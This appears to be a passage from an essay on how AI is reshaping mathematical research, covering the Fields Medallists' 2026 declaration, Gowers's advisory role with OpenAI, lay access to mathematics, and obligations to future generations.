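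On 11 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists published a shorter and angrier declaration. They wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They argued that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions new ideas need. More than 7,200 people signed within five days. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regrets that the 25 had no time to consult their colleagues first. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026) finds this haste ironic, because the 25 had criticised companies for rushing to announce results. He adds that mathematicians have not taken good care of students and ideas either.

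M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, also writes in Proofs and Prompts that he agrees with the medallists about understanding but found their declaration unsatisfying. He argues that there was never any reason to expect companies' commercial goals to match mathematicians'. Universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, so he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing them. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for changes to those rewards.

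Gowers had another reason for not signing. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including himself, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He did not want to tell either group that it had the wrong temperament. This matters for self-governance because a community can control its own questions without agreeing on why it asks them.

Gowers also belongs to a nine-member advisory group hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, along with Ravi Vakil, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration. The group formed in September 2026 to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research, and it began by advising OpenAI on how to release the results of an internal model. Gowers has said that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

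The advisory group probably gives mathematicians more influence inside a company than either declaration does. But it can only advise, and on Pettit's account a master who listens to advice is still a master. To help govern OpenAI's work on mathematics, the group's members would need powers the company couldn't take away at will, such as a right to see certain information or to delay a release.

Gowers argues in his July 2026 post on the Leiden Declaration that mathematicians already have a lot of power over which questions matter. He doubts that a company which solved many problems they found dull could change their minds with its money. Usually, mathematicians say a system can do one thing but not another, and the company then tries to make it do the other. The year's results support him. Companies worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations because mathematicians had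 made them famous. But a company that wants publicity has little reason to work on questions that only a few specialists care about or that have no clear answer to announce.

### Easier mathematics for more people

Giving mathematicians control does not give everyone control, because the public never chose mathematicians to speak for it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the priorities of science should reflect human purposes. If mathematicians want to keep their way of working mainly because they enjoy it, other people may reasonably ask why their enjoyment should count for so much.

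Gowers imagines a future in which AI has solved many problems, proof assistants have checked the solutions, and a language model can explain them in as much detail as anyone wants. He would miss the satisfaction of struggling with a problem for months. But he doubts that the pleasure of "a tiny fraction of the world's population" justifies resisting an easier way to do mathematics. He thinks people might get used to theorems that belong to nobody, much as they accept that stars aren't named after astronomers.

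Gowers is right that mathematicians' pleasure alone is a weak reason to resist. Laypeople might gain agency from AI, because they have always depended on experts who could ignore them, and who sometimes ignored people who deserved attention. Srinivasa Ramanujan was working as a clerk in Madras when he wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge in 1913. By most accounts, two other eminent mathematicians had already sent his theorems back. Today he could use an AI system to identify which of his results were new, and a proof assistant could certify them regardless of what anyone thought of him.

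A layperson with more modest talents could benefit too. AI lets laypeople ask about far more mathematics, though it doesn't by itself enable them to judge the answers. Suppose someone notices that the running totals of the cubes, 1, 9, 36, 100 and 225, are all squares. An AI system can explain why and suggest what to try next. If it wrongly added that the running totals of the fifth powers are also squares, the person could reject this at once, because 1 + 32 is 33. But they would need years of training to test a claim about the zeros of the zeta function.

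The evidence about who has gained access comes mostly from individual reports. Gowers used an AI system called Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean, but he is a Fields Medallist and could judge whether the result stated what he meant. Sang-il Oum, of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, reports a less welcome effect in iNews24's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026). He has seen many more papers in which people from outside mathematics use a language model to build a counterexample to a small problem, often without understanding the content. These people chose their own question, which is part of epistemic agency, but they could not weigh the reasons for the answer.

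Researchers may not gain equally either. Gowers thinks the community should worry about mathematicians who can't get access to good models, and Woit's complaint suggests that unequal access to the best agents already divides the profession. AI may therefore narrow the gap between laypeople and experts while widening the one between experts inside and outside AI companies.

Gowers also sees a danger in very good explanations. If everyone learned mathematics from a private tutor, people might no longer have much in common to discuss. A benign language model could solve this by deliberately teaching many people the same things, but he notes that a model capable of such social engineering would raise safety issues. That model would be much like Pettit's kind master, because people might be happy with everything it taught them and still have no say in what it taught.

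### What people owe to later generations

Hadari and Koberda admit they know of no way to prove the value of self-governance without assuming other values. They think the strongest reason to preserve people's intellectual agency is a duty to later generations. To test this argument, they imagine an extreme future in which humans can never reach the frontier of mathematics, even with AI's help.

Hadari and Koberda's argument has three moral premises. First, human flourishing is an end in itself, and it includes using one's capacities for thought and judgment. Second, participating in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even if someone else already knows the result or could find it faster. Third, people alive today owe later generations the conditions for developing these capacities. Since people acquire these capacities through a kind of apprenticeship, Hadari and Koberda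 conclude that present generations should not destroy the cultures and institutions that provide it.

None of these premises is about the frontier. A student who works out why the odd numbers add up to squares exercises her judgment however far ahead the machines are. Chess players already have a thriving tradition of this kind. So the argument doesn't require people to be at the frontier, and Hadari and Koberda do not ask that people keep a monopoly on research or preserve today's journals and departments.

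The argument does not settle how much mathematics to preserve. Its premises also support preserving philosophy, music and many other demanding pursuits, and no society can fund them all generously. Later generations may not want to study mathematics, but keeping at least a modest community of mathematicians leaves them the choice. People rarely want to do something they have never encountered, and a lost tradition could take decades to revive.

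This argument also does not protect people from domination. A country could teach mathematics superbly and let anyone spend a lifetime on it, while one company owns every system that works at the frontier and decides what those systems investigate and publish. The country's citizens might flourish just as Hadari and Koberda hope, and the country would have met its duty to give later generations the conditions to develop their minds. But it would have left them little control over what they learn from the frontier.

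That control may require some people to stay close to the frontier, although how close depends on the task. To reject a false theorem, they need only understand its formal statement and run a checker. To decide which problem a machine should work on next, they need to know how an answer would be useful. In subjects such as medicine, where no program can certify a result, they must also know enough to design a trial that would expose a machine's mistake. If the frontier moved as far away as Hadari and Koberda imagine, people could still teach their children to think mathematically, but those children might have little say over what the machines investigated.
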